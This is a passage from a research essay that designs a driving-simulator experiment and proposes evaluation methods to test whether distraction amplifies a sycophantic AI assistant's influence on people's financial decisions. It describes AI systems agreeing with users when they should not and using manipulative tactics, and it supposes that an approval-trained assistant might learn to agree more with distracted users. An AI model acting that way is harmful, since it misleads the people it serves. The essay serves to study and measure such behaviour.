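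Coders should also mark which thoughts merely repeat the assistant. A distracted participant who writes "low risk, good interest" may have judged the loan favourably or may just remember the phrase. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people who had talked to a language model about a dilemma later wrote advice that shared vocabulary with its messages. To check whether the shared topic alone explained this, the researchers also compared each person's advice with messages another participant had received about the same dilemma from the same company's model. The advice was closer to the person's own conversation. Here, comparing each participant's thoughts with both the recording they heard and the one other participants heard would help to show which thoughts were borrowed.

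To check that the agreeable answer sounds agreeable, it would be better to have separate, attentive raters score the recordings before the experiment begins than to rely on participants' ratings. Rehani and colleagues developed their sycophancy scale with people who read conversations and passed two attention checks. A distracted listener may rate an answer as less sycophantic only because they missed part of it.

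### Sending the money now or later

The main outcome should be what people do with the £10. Straight after the answer, the assistant would ask whether to send the money now, keep it, or decide the next day. The third option matters because a driver who knows they can't think properly may sensibly put the decision off. Without it, the experiment would force distracted people into a choice they might avoid in real life.

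*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) measured an AI's persuasion by people's decisions about money. Among people who had not received the study's training about language models, the AI succeeded with 41 of 54 in a donation task (76%) but only 11 of 34 in a payment task (32%). If three-quarters of people send the money after a neutral answer, an agreeable answer can't raise the figure by much, so a pilot should find terms for the loan that about half of participants accept.

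The researchers would then ask participants for their opinions and how confident they are in them, and ask again a week later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes a temporary shift in people's values after they talked to language models, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts that views formed without much thought will fade. An interaction effect on opinions might therefore be clear on the first day but gone a week later.

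But a money transfer remains in effect after the opinion behind it fades. Suppose that agreement leads an extra 10 in every 100 distracted people to send the money, and that a week later 8 of those 10 think it was a mistake. A survey then would show that agreement had changed the opinions of only 2 in 100, although 10 in 100 had sent the money. If most of the 10 had instead chosen to wait a day and then decided not to send it, distraction would have done little harm, however enthusiastic they sounded in the car.

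Repeating a question can make people stick to their first answer. Frantzi and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring opinions of feminism with a single question, placed among others about social media and climate change. The loan experiment could do the same. Participants should also answer the question about the money before giving an opinion, so that stating the opinion does not commit them to a decision.

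Some participants will not return for the follow-up, and more may drop out of one group than another. Even excluding people whose first connection failed, 3.7% of participants in the baseline AI treatment of *Just the Facts* dropped out, compared with about 1% of those who received a single message or were in the control group. If people who struggled with the steering were the least likely to return, the distracted group would look more attentive a week later than it had been. Dropout is less of a problem for the decision in the simulator because almost everyone who hears the answer will make it.

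### Attention checks would remove the people who matter

Researchers usually try to exclude inattentive participants. Jones and colleagues excluded 17 of the 140 people they recruited for their first experiment, 14 for failing at least one of three attention checks, two for answering the opening questions in under five seconds on average, and one for looking things up. Cheng and colleagues dropped 32 of 832 people from their live study for failing a check. Before the tasks began, Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of participants for repeated mistakes on attention and comprehension questions.

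These rules suit studies of how advice affects people who read it. Jones and colleagues put their checks among the opening questions, so the advice could not have affected who passed. But in an experiment on distraction, the steering task would be part of the reason people failed a check given during or after the assistant's answer.

Suppose that agreement moves attentive people 0.2 points toward lending. Of the distracted people, 60% keep up with the answer and also move 0.2 points, while 40% lose track of the reasons, go along with the approval and move 0.5 points. The average for distracted people is:

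0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32

The true interaction effect is 0.12. If the researchers exclude the 40% for failing a question about the reasons, the distracted average falls to 0.2 and the interaction effect disappears. This error can also hide a protective effect. If the 40% had heard nothing and not moved, the true interaction effect would be −0.08, and excluding them would again produce an estimate of zero.

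Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn that researchers distort their estimates when they drop people, or adjust the analysis, based on something the experiment itself could have changed. Dropping people who fail the check could bias the result even if failure rates were equal, since steering might cause different kinds of people to fail. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* adds that excluding inattentive people can bias a randomised experiment if something else affects both their attention and the outcome. Here, interest in money could make people listen more closely and also lend less. The paper recommends adjusting for such variables, which helps only if the researchers have thought of and measured them.

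Participants who click through the survey without reading the questions are a separate problem. They are unlike a driver, who may care a great deal about the answer but has to watch the road. Random assignment spreads careless participants evenly across the groups, but they add noise, and we can learn little about anyone's savings from their answers.

The solution is to measure carelessness before assigning anyone to a group. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, propose that everyone read the same short passage about a policy before the experiment and answer factual questions about it. The passage is unrelated to the treatment, so the treatment cannot affect the score. In the loan experiment, participants would do this while the simulator was parked. The researchers could then see whether the interaction effect differed between careful and careless people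 without dropping either group. Dropping those who fail even this early check can exclude people whose minds wander easily, who may be most affected by a second task.

Some exclusions are still reasonable. Researchers can check in advance whether people can hear the assistant and exclude those who can't. Before random assignment, *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026) excluded people who failed a sound check twice. It also registered three exclusion rules, which kept 93.7%, 100% and 93.5% of the 3,845 people assigned to groups. Reporting the results under each rule lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on who was left out.

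Checks are also inaccurate. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, reanalysed an experiment with four attention checks, whose pass rates ranged from 69% to 81%. The correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47, so many people passed one and failed another. In a second experiment, people who received advice on spotting false news answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got any given question right, but only 66% got all three right. Some of the others had probably understood the advice and answered a question wrong by mistake.

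Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate how many people were really attentive, provided that an error on one check does not make an error on another more likely among people with the same true attention and background. With further assumptions, researchers can also estimate the treatment's effect on the attentive. In the experiment with four checks, that effect was larger than both the effect on everyone and the effect on those who had passed.

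Their method could estimate how many distracted participants took in the assistant's reasons, but it is less suitable for the main question. When the treatment can affect whether people engage with it, the method assumes that the treatment has no average effect on those who would not engage in either condition. That assumption may not hold here, because a driver who missed every reason but heard "That sounds like a good idea" might still send the money. The main analysis should therefore keep all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they were listening.

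### How many people it would take

An interaction effect is much harder to detect than a simple difference between two groups. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman explains why. Suppose that N people are divided equally between the groups and that their outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is:

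difference between two groups: 2σ ÷ √N

interaction effect across four groups: 4σ ÷ √N

The interaction effect has twice the standard error because it combines four averages instead of two, each from a quarter of the participants instead of half.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear that threshold four times in five. If agreement moves people 0.30 SD on average, detecting it takes:

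N = (2 × 2.8 ÷ 0.30)² ≈ 350

If the interaction effect is half as large, at 0.15 SD, detecting it takes:

N = (4 × 2.8 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 5,600

The second figure is 16 times the first, because the standard error is twice as large and the effect is half as large. In this example, agreement would move distracted people 0.375 SD and attentive people 0.225 SD. If about half of participants send the money, an interaction effect of 0.15 SD is roughly 7.5 percentage points.

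A study with only 350 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting that interaction effect. If the result were significant, it would probably greatly overstate the effect, since significant estimates in Gelman's simulation of this situation average more than three times the true effect. A striking result from a small study of distracted users would therefore be a reason for caution.

How many times more people the study needs depends on how much the effect differs between groups. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers an effect that is 70% smaller in one group than in another. If the original two-group study had 100 people, the four-group study needs 800. The blog also warns against the common shortcut of claiming an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in the other. The effect of agreement might have a p-value of 0.04 among distracted people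 and 0.06 among attentive ones, even though the two effects are almost the same size.

The 5,600 people cover only one kind of reason. Testing the interaction effect separately for sound and unsound reasons takes that many for each, or 11,200 in all. Thought disruption is cheaper to test because it predicts opposite signs. If the interaction effects are −0.15 and +0.15 SD, the difference between them is 0.30. Its standard error across eight groups is 8σ ÷ √N, so the required number is:

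N = (8 × 2.8 ÷ 0.30)² ≈ 5,600

Even these numbers may be optimistic. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions grew by 0.18 SD compared with the ordinary chatbot (from −0.216 to −0.033, relative to no advice). Each side accounted for about half of that, so the extra sycophancy moved a typical person only about 0.09 SD. The difference between an agreeable assistant and a neutral one could be larger, since their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. But if agreement had an effect of 0.09 SD and distraction changed it by half that, detecting the change would take about 62,000 people.

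The experiment would need fewer people if each made more than one decision, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. In the loan experiment, each person could make one decision while steering and another, about a different loan, while the car drove itself. The number of people needed to detect an interaction effect of 0.15 SD would fall from 5,600 to about 2,800 even if a person's two decisions were unrelated, and to about 1,400 if they had a correlation of 0.5. Each person should hear the same type of assistant both times, because someone who heard an agreeable answer and then a neutral one might work out what the experiment was about. The order of the two drives would have to vary from person to person, since people may become warier, or better at steering, the second time.

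Most participants could steer a simple simulated car in a web browser, since a laboratory is unlikely to put thousands of people through a full driving simulator. A few hundred others could use a realistic simulator to check that the two tasks impose a similar mental load. Data from this smaller group alone would not be enough to detect the interaction effect.

With 5,600 people, a 95% confidence interval for the interaction effect would extend about 0.10 SD either side of the estimate. A result of zero would rule out large effects but not small ones. The researchers should state in advance the smallest effect that would concern them, because an increase of one percentage point in loans might be trivial when £10 is at stake but serious when people's savings are.

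### Bad advice and real roads

The experiment should be run in a driving simulator because it deliberately gives people poor advice while they are busy. Monk and colleagues found that drivers can talk to an assistant on real roads with fairly low risk, but that doesn't show it would be safe to increase the load until drivers can no longer think about what they hear. Xiang and colleagues also used a simulator, though they note that real settings still need study. A simulator also lets researchers time a difficult junction to coincide with a particular sentence, which they couldn't do in real traffic.

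Participants should know beforehand that the study involves some deception. Jones and colleagues stated this on their consent form and promised a full explanation at the end. Researchers should word the form carefully, because a hint that the advice is biased could make participants suspicious. If attentive participants used the hint more than distracted ones, the form itself would create an interaction effect.

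After their study, Frantzi and colleagues told participants its purpose, the AI's instructions and that language models can be wrong, and gave them further reading. People who heard unsound reasons need more than that. The warning labels tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot but didn't reliably reduce its influence, so telling participants that the assistant was biased may not undo the effect of what it told them. The debriefing should explain what is wrong with each unsound reason and add the risks that the assistant left out. Participants should read it after the drive, when they can pay attention to it, and keep a copy.

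A full explanation on the first day would spoil the one-week follow-up, but delaying the explanation would leave people with bad advice for a week. An artificial loan between strangers limits the harm, because reasons for trusting another participant with £10 have little bearing on anyone's own savings. The researchers could also repay everyone who lost money, and tell them so only after the last question. If they used participants' real financial plans instead, they should explain everything before anyone left the simulator and drop the follow-up.

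## Accounting for attention in safety evaluations

The loan experiment would measure how people's attention changes the effect of agreement on them. Before releasing a model, developers usually measure how often it sides with users when it shouldn't. In these tests, they tend to assume that the user is undistracted and takes in the whole reply. No known sycophancy benchmark records or varies the user's attention, and neither does any known manipulation test from a developer or public institute.

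### What current tests score

Many sycophancy benchmarks involve no real users. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad. They asked each model every question 30 times and kept the topics on which it gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. Then they started new conversations in which the user preferred the opposite. Depending on the model, between 5% and 56% of replies switched to the user's side.

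The user's part came from templates such as "I am considering ...". The researchers also told the models not to mention the user's preference, so that each reply would read like an answer to a neutral question. This instruction makes reversals easier to study, but it removes remarks like "I like your choice", which may be all a driver hears at a busy junction.

Other benchmarks score different features of the text. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure. It also describes SycoDrift, which labels each user claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that graders can tell appropriate agreement from harmful agreement. SYAUDIO adds speech and background noise but, like the others, scores only the model's answers.

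*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none captured how people perceive it. Rehani and colleagues have since built a scale for perceived sycophancy, but they developed it with attentive readers.

Developers' reports also focus on the model. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging or moralizing. OpenAI tests for unhealthy emotional reliance by having other language models grade the replies, much as the UK AI Security Institute did in its study of wording. Such tests can show that a new model agrees less than an old one, but not how either model affects a distracted person.

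Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of models' effects on people, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated a view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then exchanged at least five rounds of text messages with a model that argued for one side. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants restated their views and could commit some of their bonus money, for example by investing it.

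This is much more relevant to the savings question because it measures decisions as well as opinions. But the participants were typing at a screen, and those in the policy studies were not allowed to leave the browser window. The researchers found that results in one subject or country often didn't carry over to another, and they recommended testing models in the settings where people will use them, which would include cars and kitchens.

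### Why a score for the text is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of the same model. They gave both the same goal but told only one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy studies, 30.3% of that version's replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% of the other's. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' policy views or led them to act.

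Some tactics may have backfired. People moved less toward the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. But they show why researchers cannot measure influence by counting the tactics in a transcript.

Counting replies that use persuasive techniques is even less informative when nearly all of them do. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations and looked for persuasive techniques, including ordinary ones such as appeals to logic. Of the 7,657 model turns they examined, 7,654 contained at least one. They defined 15 styles of user response, including emotional venting, arguing and asking for facts, but none for a busy user.

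A sycophancy score based only on a transcript cannot show whether distraction makes an answer more persuasive. If an attentive driver and a distracted one hear the same recording about a loan, the transcript gets the same score both times, even if the recording persuades one driver more than the other. Transcript scores can still measure how often an assistant gives sycophantic answers, but developers need human data to estimate how much those answers persuade people.

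### What an evaluation could add

Developers could start by writing two versions of each question the simulated user asks, a full one that someone might type at a desk and a clipped one that someone might say while driving. The facts of the loan would stay the same, so a good assistant should be equally willing to bring up repayment. If it did so less often after the clipped version, developers would know that the shorter wording had produced a worse answer. Ideally, the clipped versions would come from recordings of busy people rather than a writer's idea of how they talk.

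They could also interrupt the conversation. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) covers tests of how voice assistants handle pauses, interruptions, background speech and tasks that change halfway through. One three-minute conversation with a simulated shop customer in *τ-Voice* (2026) included street noise, eight interruptions by the user, 12 gaps in the audio and a remark meant for someone else, which the assistant wrongly answered.

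These voice tests mostly score turn-taking and whether the assistant completes the task. Developers could add the same disturbances to conversations about advice and check whether the assistant still gives its warnings. Suppose a driver asks about lending someone money. The assistant says the loan sounds generous and is about to warn about repayment when the driver says "hang on" to deal with a lorry. A good assistant would return to the warning afterwards. One that resumed with "So, shall I send it?" would have given the driver a one-sided answer, even though its planned reply was balanced.

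Researchers could run a simpler test without audio by cutting each written reply off at several points and grading what is left. If 100 replies are balanced in full but 60 of them mention no risk in the first half, a listener who stops following halfway will hear 60 one-sided answers. An ordinary benchmark, which grades full replies, would count none of them as one-sided. Cutting off the end imitates distraction only crudely, since people also miss words in the middle, but it would identify assistants that put their warnings last.

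Evaluations should cover contexts that place different demands on the user. A driver can't look at a screen or stop the traffic. Someone cooking can usually turn down the heat and listen again, but may have wet hands, a noisy extractor fan and a timer about to go off. A test that labelled both users "distracted" and averaged their results could miss a problem that arises only in the car. Developers should publish results for each attention state along with the overall average.

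### Simulated users

Running thousands of interrupted conversations with real people would be slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to have a language model play the user. Many evaluations already do this, and their results depend partly on which model is used. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators gave more uniformly positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

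Overly positive simulated users are a problem for a test of agreement because they might welcome a reply that a real person would find suspicious. Akbulut and colleagues also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, so a simulator can change what the assistant does as well as how the user responds. Anthropic declined to draw a conclusion from one influence test of its Mythos 5.1 model, partly because the targets were simulated.

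#### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

In June 2026, Moore and colleagues published a user simulator designed to model more realistically how people change their minds. It stores the simulated user's beliefs as a network of probabilities, in which belief in one claim affects belief in others. A plain language model playing a user has no separate record of that user's beliefs. For a proposition such as "social media makes people stupid", the network might include a belief about whether short videos reduce attention span.

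The simulator handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores which beliefs each claim bears on, in which direction, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula based on Bayes' rule raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, and the change spreads through the network.
3. A language model writes the user's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

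In the second step, a claim's relevance and rhetorical strength determine its force. For a claim that fully supports a belief, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (1 + force)

Suppose a simulated driver thinks there is a 50% chance that the relative will repay, or odds of 1 to 1. A supporting claim with a force of 0.5 raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. To represent distraction, researchers might halve the force to 0.25, so that the same claim would raise the probability only to about 56%. They could also delete some claims before the update, as if the driver had missed them. Moore and colleagues did not try either change.

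In one of several checks on the simulator, GPT-5.4 rated how human the user seemed, from 0 to 100, in 50 conversations with each kind of user. Real people scored 80.0, the new simulator 81.3 and a plain language model 64.7. The scores show that the simulator looked human to another language model, which is weaker evidence than a match with people's actual changes of mind.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of another person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the new simulator, 0.145 for the plain model, and 0.151 when they used a real person's answers as the prediction. A simulator can have a lower error than a real person by giving typical answers, because individuals vary a lot. The differences were small and came from a single proposition,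 so Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot result.

The simulators differed more clearly when a persuader gave no real arguments and only repeated that the proposition was true or false. Across matched conversations, this repetition changed the plain model's stated beliefs more than GPT-5's real arguments did, but changed the new simulator's less. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, it raised the plain model's agreement from 3% to 92%. A developer who used such a model as a stand-in for drivers might conclude that approval alone is highly persuasive, when only the simulator was so easily persuaded.

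The new simulator is still a poor stand-in for a distracted driver with an agreeable assistant. Its human comparison data came from conversations in which the AI argued against the person's leaning, not for it. Moore and colleagues excluded people whose messages averaged under ten characters or who took less than five seconds on average to reply, and a busy driver might well do both. They also say they did not try to represent peripheral influence in the simulator. It has no step in which the user thinks of an objection that nobody has raised, so it could not show distraction suppressing such objections.

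#### Telling a model to act distracted

It would be easier to put "you are driving and distracted" in the simulated user's instructions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes similar prompts, which specify users with limited patience and cognitive load, require the user's life story to explain any distraction, and instruct the model not to apologize or summarize what the assistant said. Such instructions probably do produce shorter and less helpful messages, which are useful for testing how an assistant copes with them.

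But a language model playing the driver can sound distracted without being distracted. It receives the assistant's whole reply as text, so it can write "sorry, what?" and still use every word of the reply when it decides about the loan.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that this gap exists. The researchers gave language models personas based on data from 473 adults, including how much each persona enjoyed thinking and how inclined it was to question a first impression. On questionnaires, the models described themselves much as their personas required. The researchers then asked them trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because a hole is empty, but many people multiply the dimensions and answer 27 cubic feet.

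In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona, including those meant to be unreflective, got full marks on both sets of questions. In runs with three other models, 49% to 85% of personas got full marks, compared with under 10% of people. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of mistakes on individual questions, so the problem may shrink with some newer models. Unlike distraction, being unreflective is a lasting trait, but simulating either requires a capable model to reason worse than it can. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) calls a related tendency "superhuman bias" and argues that simulators need an explicit model of what the user knows and can process.

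Even the conversational style of simulated users may be unrealistic. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people carrying out tasks in a virtual world replied to the assistant within ten time steps only 2% of the time, while simulated users did so 79% of the time, though their messages were of similar length. Many busy people may simply not reply to an assistant, and a model that has to write a message on every turn cannot simulate that.

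#### Data for calibrating a simulator

To make a simulator respond realistically to load, researchers need to know how load changes people's choices. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports such data from 1,648 people. Before making a choice, participants had either an easy chat with a chatbot or a demanding one in which they had to compare and remember figures. Pilli and Nallur then checked whether the wording of the options, or labelling one as the existing arrangement, affected people more after the demanding chat.

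They report that load strengthened two of three wording effects and had no clear influence on preference for the existing arrangement. The two increases are less certain than they appear, because with about 44 people in each group they are only about 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors from zero, and neither would be significant by the usual standard. The published confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of that size.

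Pilli and Nallur also used seven language models to predict the participants' choices. Most did not reproduce load's effect on the biases, and GPT-5 tended to get the direction wrong. GPT-4.1 came closest when told to be highly susceptible to bias, but it then showed biases where people had none. A related study, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, found that models given such instructions exaggerated the bias every time. When Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' chat messages with random text, the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed, which suggests that the predictions depended little on what each person had said.

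The loan experiment could supply most of the calibration data for agreement bias. But most of its participants would hear recorded answers, so it would show little about what busy people say to an assistant. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) describes a practical way to find out. Thirty people sat in a parked car and talked to an AI assistant while the researchers logged what they said. For half the time, they also did a tracking task that imitated the load of driving. The study was about distraction and usability, not persuasion.

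Researchers should then test the simulator on people whose data they did not use to build it. It has to reproduce the interaction between agreement and distraction, as well as each group's average opinion. If agreement shifts attentive people's opinions by 0.2 points and distracted people's by 0.3, a simulator that gives 0.25 for both is close for each group but can't answer this question, because it misses the difference between them.

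### Weighting the results by use

With a rate of sycophantic answers and an effect per answer for each attention state, developers could estimate the average effect of an assistant's sycophancy:

average effect = sum over attention states of (share of use × rate of sycophantic answers × effect per sycophantic answer)

The effect is the difference between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one, as in the interaction formula. In this invented case, it is in points on a scale of support for the user's plan:

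| Attention state | Share of use | Rate | Effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Distracted | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| All use | 1.0 | | | 0.072 |

A developer who assumed everyone was attentive would calculate an average effect of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060, which is a sixth too low. If distraction weakened the effect of each answer to 0.10, the distracted row would contribute only 0.008 and the average would be 0.056, so the developer's estimate would be too high.

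The two estimates are equal when the distracted effect is 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.20, each sycophantic answer sways distracted users less than attentive ones, but distracted users receive enough additional ones to raise the average anyway. A developer therefore can't dismiss distracted use just because the interaction effect is negative.

The average also doesn't show the difference between distracted and attentive users. In the table, a typical answer moves a distracted user 0.12 points (0.40 × 0.30), twice as far as it moves an attentive one. The overall figure of 0.072 therefore understates the influence on someone who mostly uses the assistant in the car.

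Topics can distort the estimate in the same way. Suppose half of attentive use concerns relationships, with a rate of 0.5 and an effect of 0.3, and half concerns health, with a rate of 0.1 and an effect of 0.1. The average rate and effect are still 0.30 and 0.20, which multiply to 0.060, but the true average effect is 0.080 because the assistant agrees most on the topic where people are easiest to sway. Jiang and colleagues found that the rate varies by topic, from 7% for the environment to 39% for education, so developers should multiply the rate by the effect for each topic before averaging.

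#### How often people use assistants while doing something else

The share of use is the least known of the three quantities. No known survey or published log study shows how often people ask AI assistants for advice while driving, cooking or working on something else. In AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026), a technology journalist reports doing more with the phone in the car since Apple's new assistant arrived, having previously used it there only for podcasts and navigation. This one account shows that such use happens, but not how common it is.

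The average effect depends considerably on the share of use that is distracted, which is unknown. With the rates and effects in the table, the average would be 0.063 if 5% of use were distracted and 0.090 if half were. Until better data exist, developers could publish the result for a range of shares instead of picking one.

Neither surveys nor logs alone would establish whether people were distracted when they used an assistant. People may not remember what they were doing when they asked a question, and drivers may not want to admit that they were driving. Logs could show that a phone was connected to a car, but not whether the car was parked or whether a passenger was speaking. Voice use is a poor measure of distraction, since people also talk to assistants while sitting at home. A brief question at random moments, such as "What else were you doing just now?", would depend less on memory,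 though nobody should have to answer it while driving.

Researchers would also need to measure how common distraction is in conversations where an assistant might endorse a bad plan. If most requests in cars are for directions or music, distracted use could be much less common in those conversations than across all requests.

### The costs of sensing attention

An assistant that knew when its user was distracted could keep its answer short, start with the main risk or suggest discussing the loan later. But it would have to infer distraction from signals such as movement, pauses, background noise or where the driver is looking. Together, these signals could reveal when someone is at home, who is with them, and perhaps whether they are tired or drunk. A microphone in a car would also pick up passengers who hadn't agreed to be monitored.

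Developers can run the evaluations without such monitoring by assigning participants to attention states in a laboratory. To estimate the share of use that occurs in each state, they could recruit volunteers, process the signals on each person's device and collect only the totals.

The inference that a user is distracted would often be wrong. A short reply is weak evidence of distraction, because some people are always brief. Suppose that 20% of users are distracted, and that a detector flags 80% of them but also 10% of attentive users. Out of 100 users, it would correctly flag 16, wrongly flag 8 and miss 4. A third of the flagged users would be attentive, and if the assistant shortened its answers for everyone flagged, those eight would lose detail that they could have used.

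The most serious risk is that someone would use the signal to influence people. Pilli and Nallur suggest that the context of a conversation could help predict when users are susceptible to bias. They hope designers will use such predictions to encourage more careful decisions, but a company could also use them to time a sales offer. Moore and colleagues warn that realistic simulators of persuasion could also help people design more effective manipulation.

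If developers trained an assistant to earn users' approval and also gave it a measure of how attentive users were, it might learn to agree more when they were too busy to object, even if nobody intended this. The law might not prevent it. Akbulut and colleagues describe Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting AI practices that exploit vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Slightly more agreeable answers in heavy traffic might not harm any one driver enough to be prohibited, even if they affected millions of drivers.

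Some protections work without detecting whether the user is distracted. An assistant could mention the most important risk early in every answer, and read back the amount and the main risk before any large transfer, whether the user is driving or at a desk. If a developer gives an assistant an attention signal, testers can send it the same question about the loan twice, marked once as coming from an attentive user and once from a distracted one, and check that it is no more likely to approve for the distracted user.
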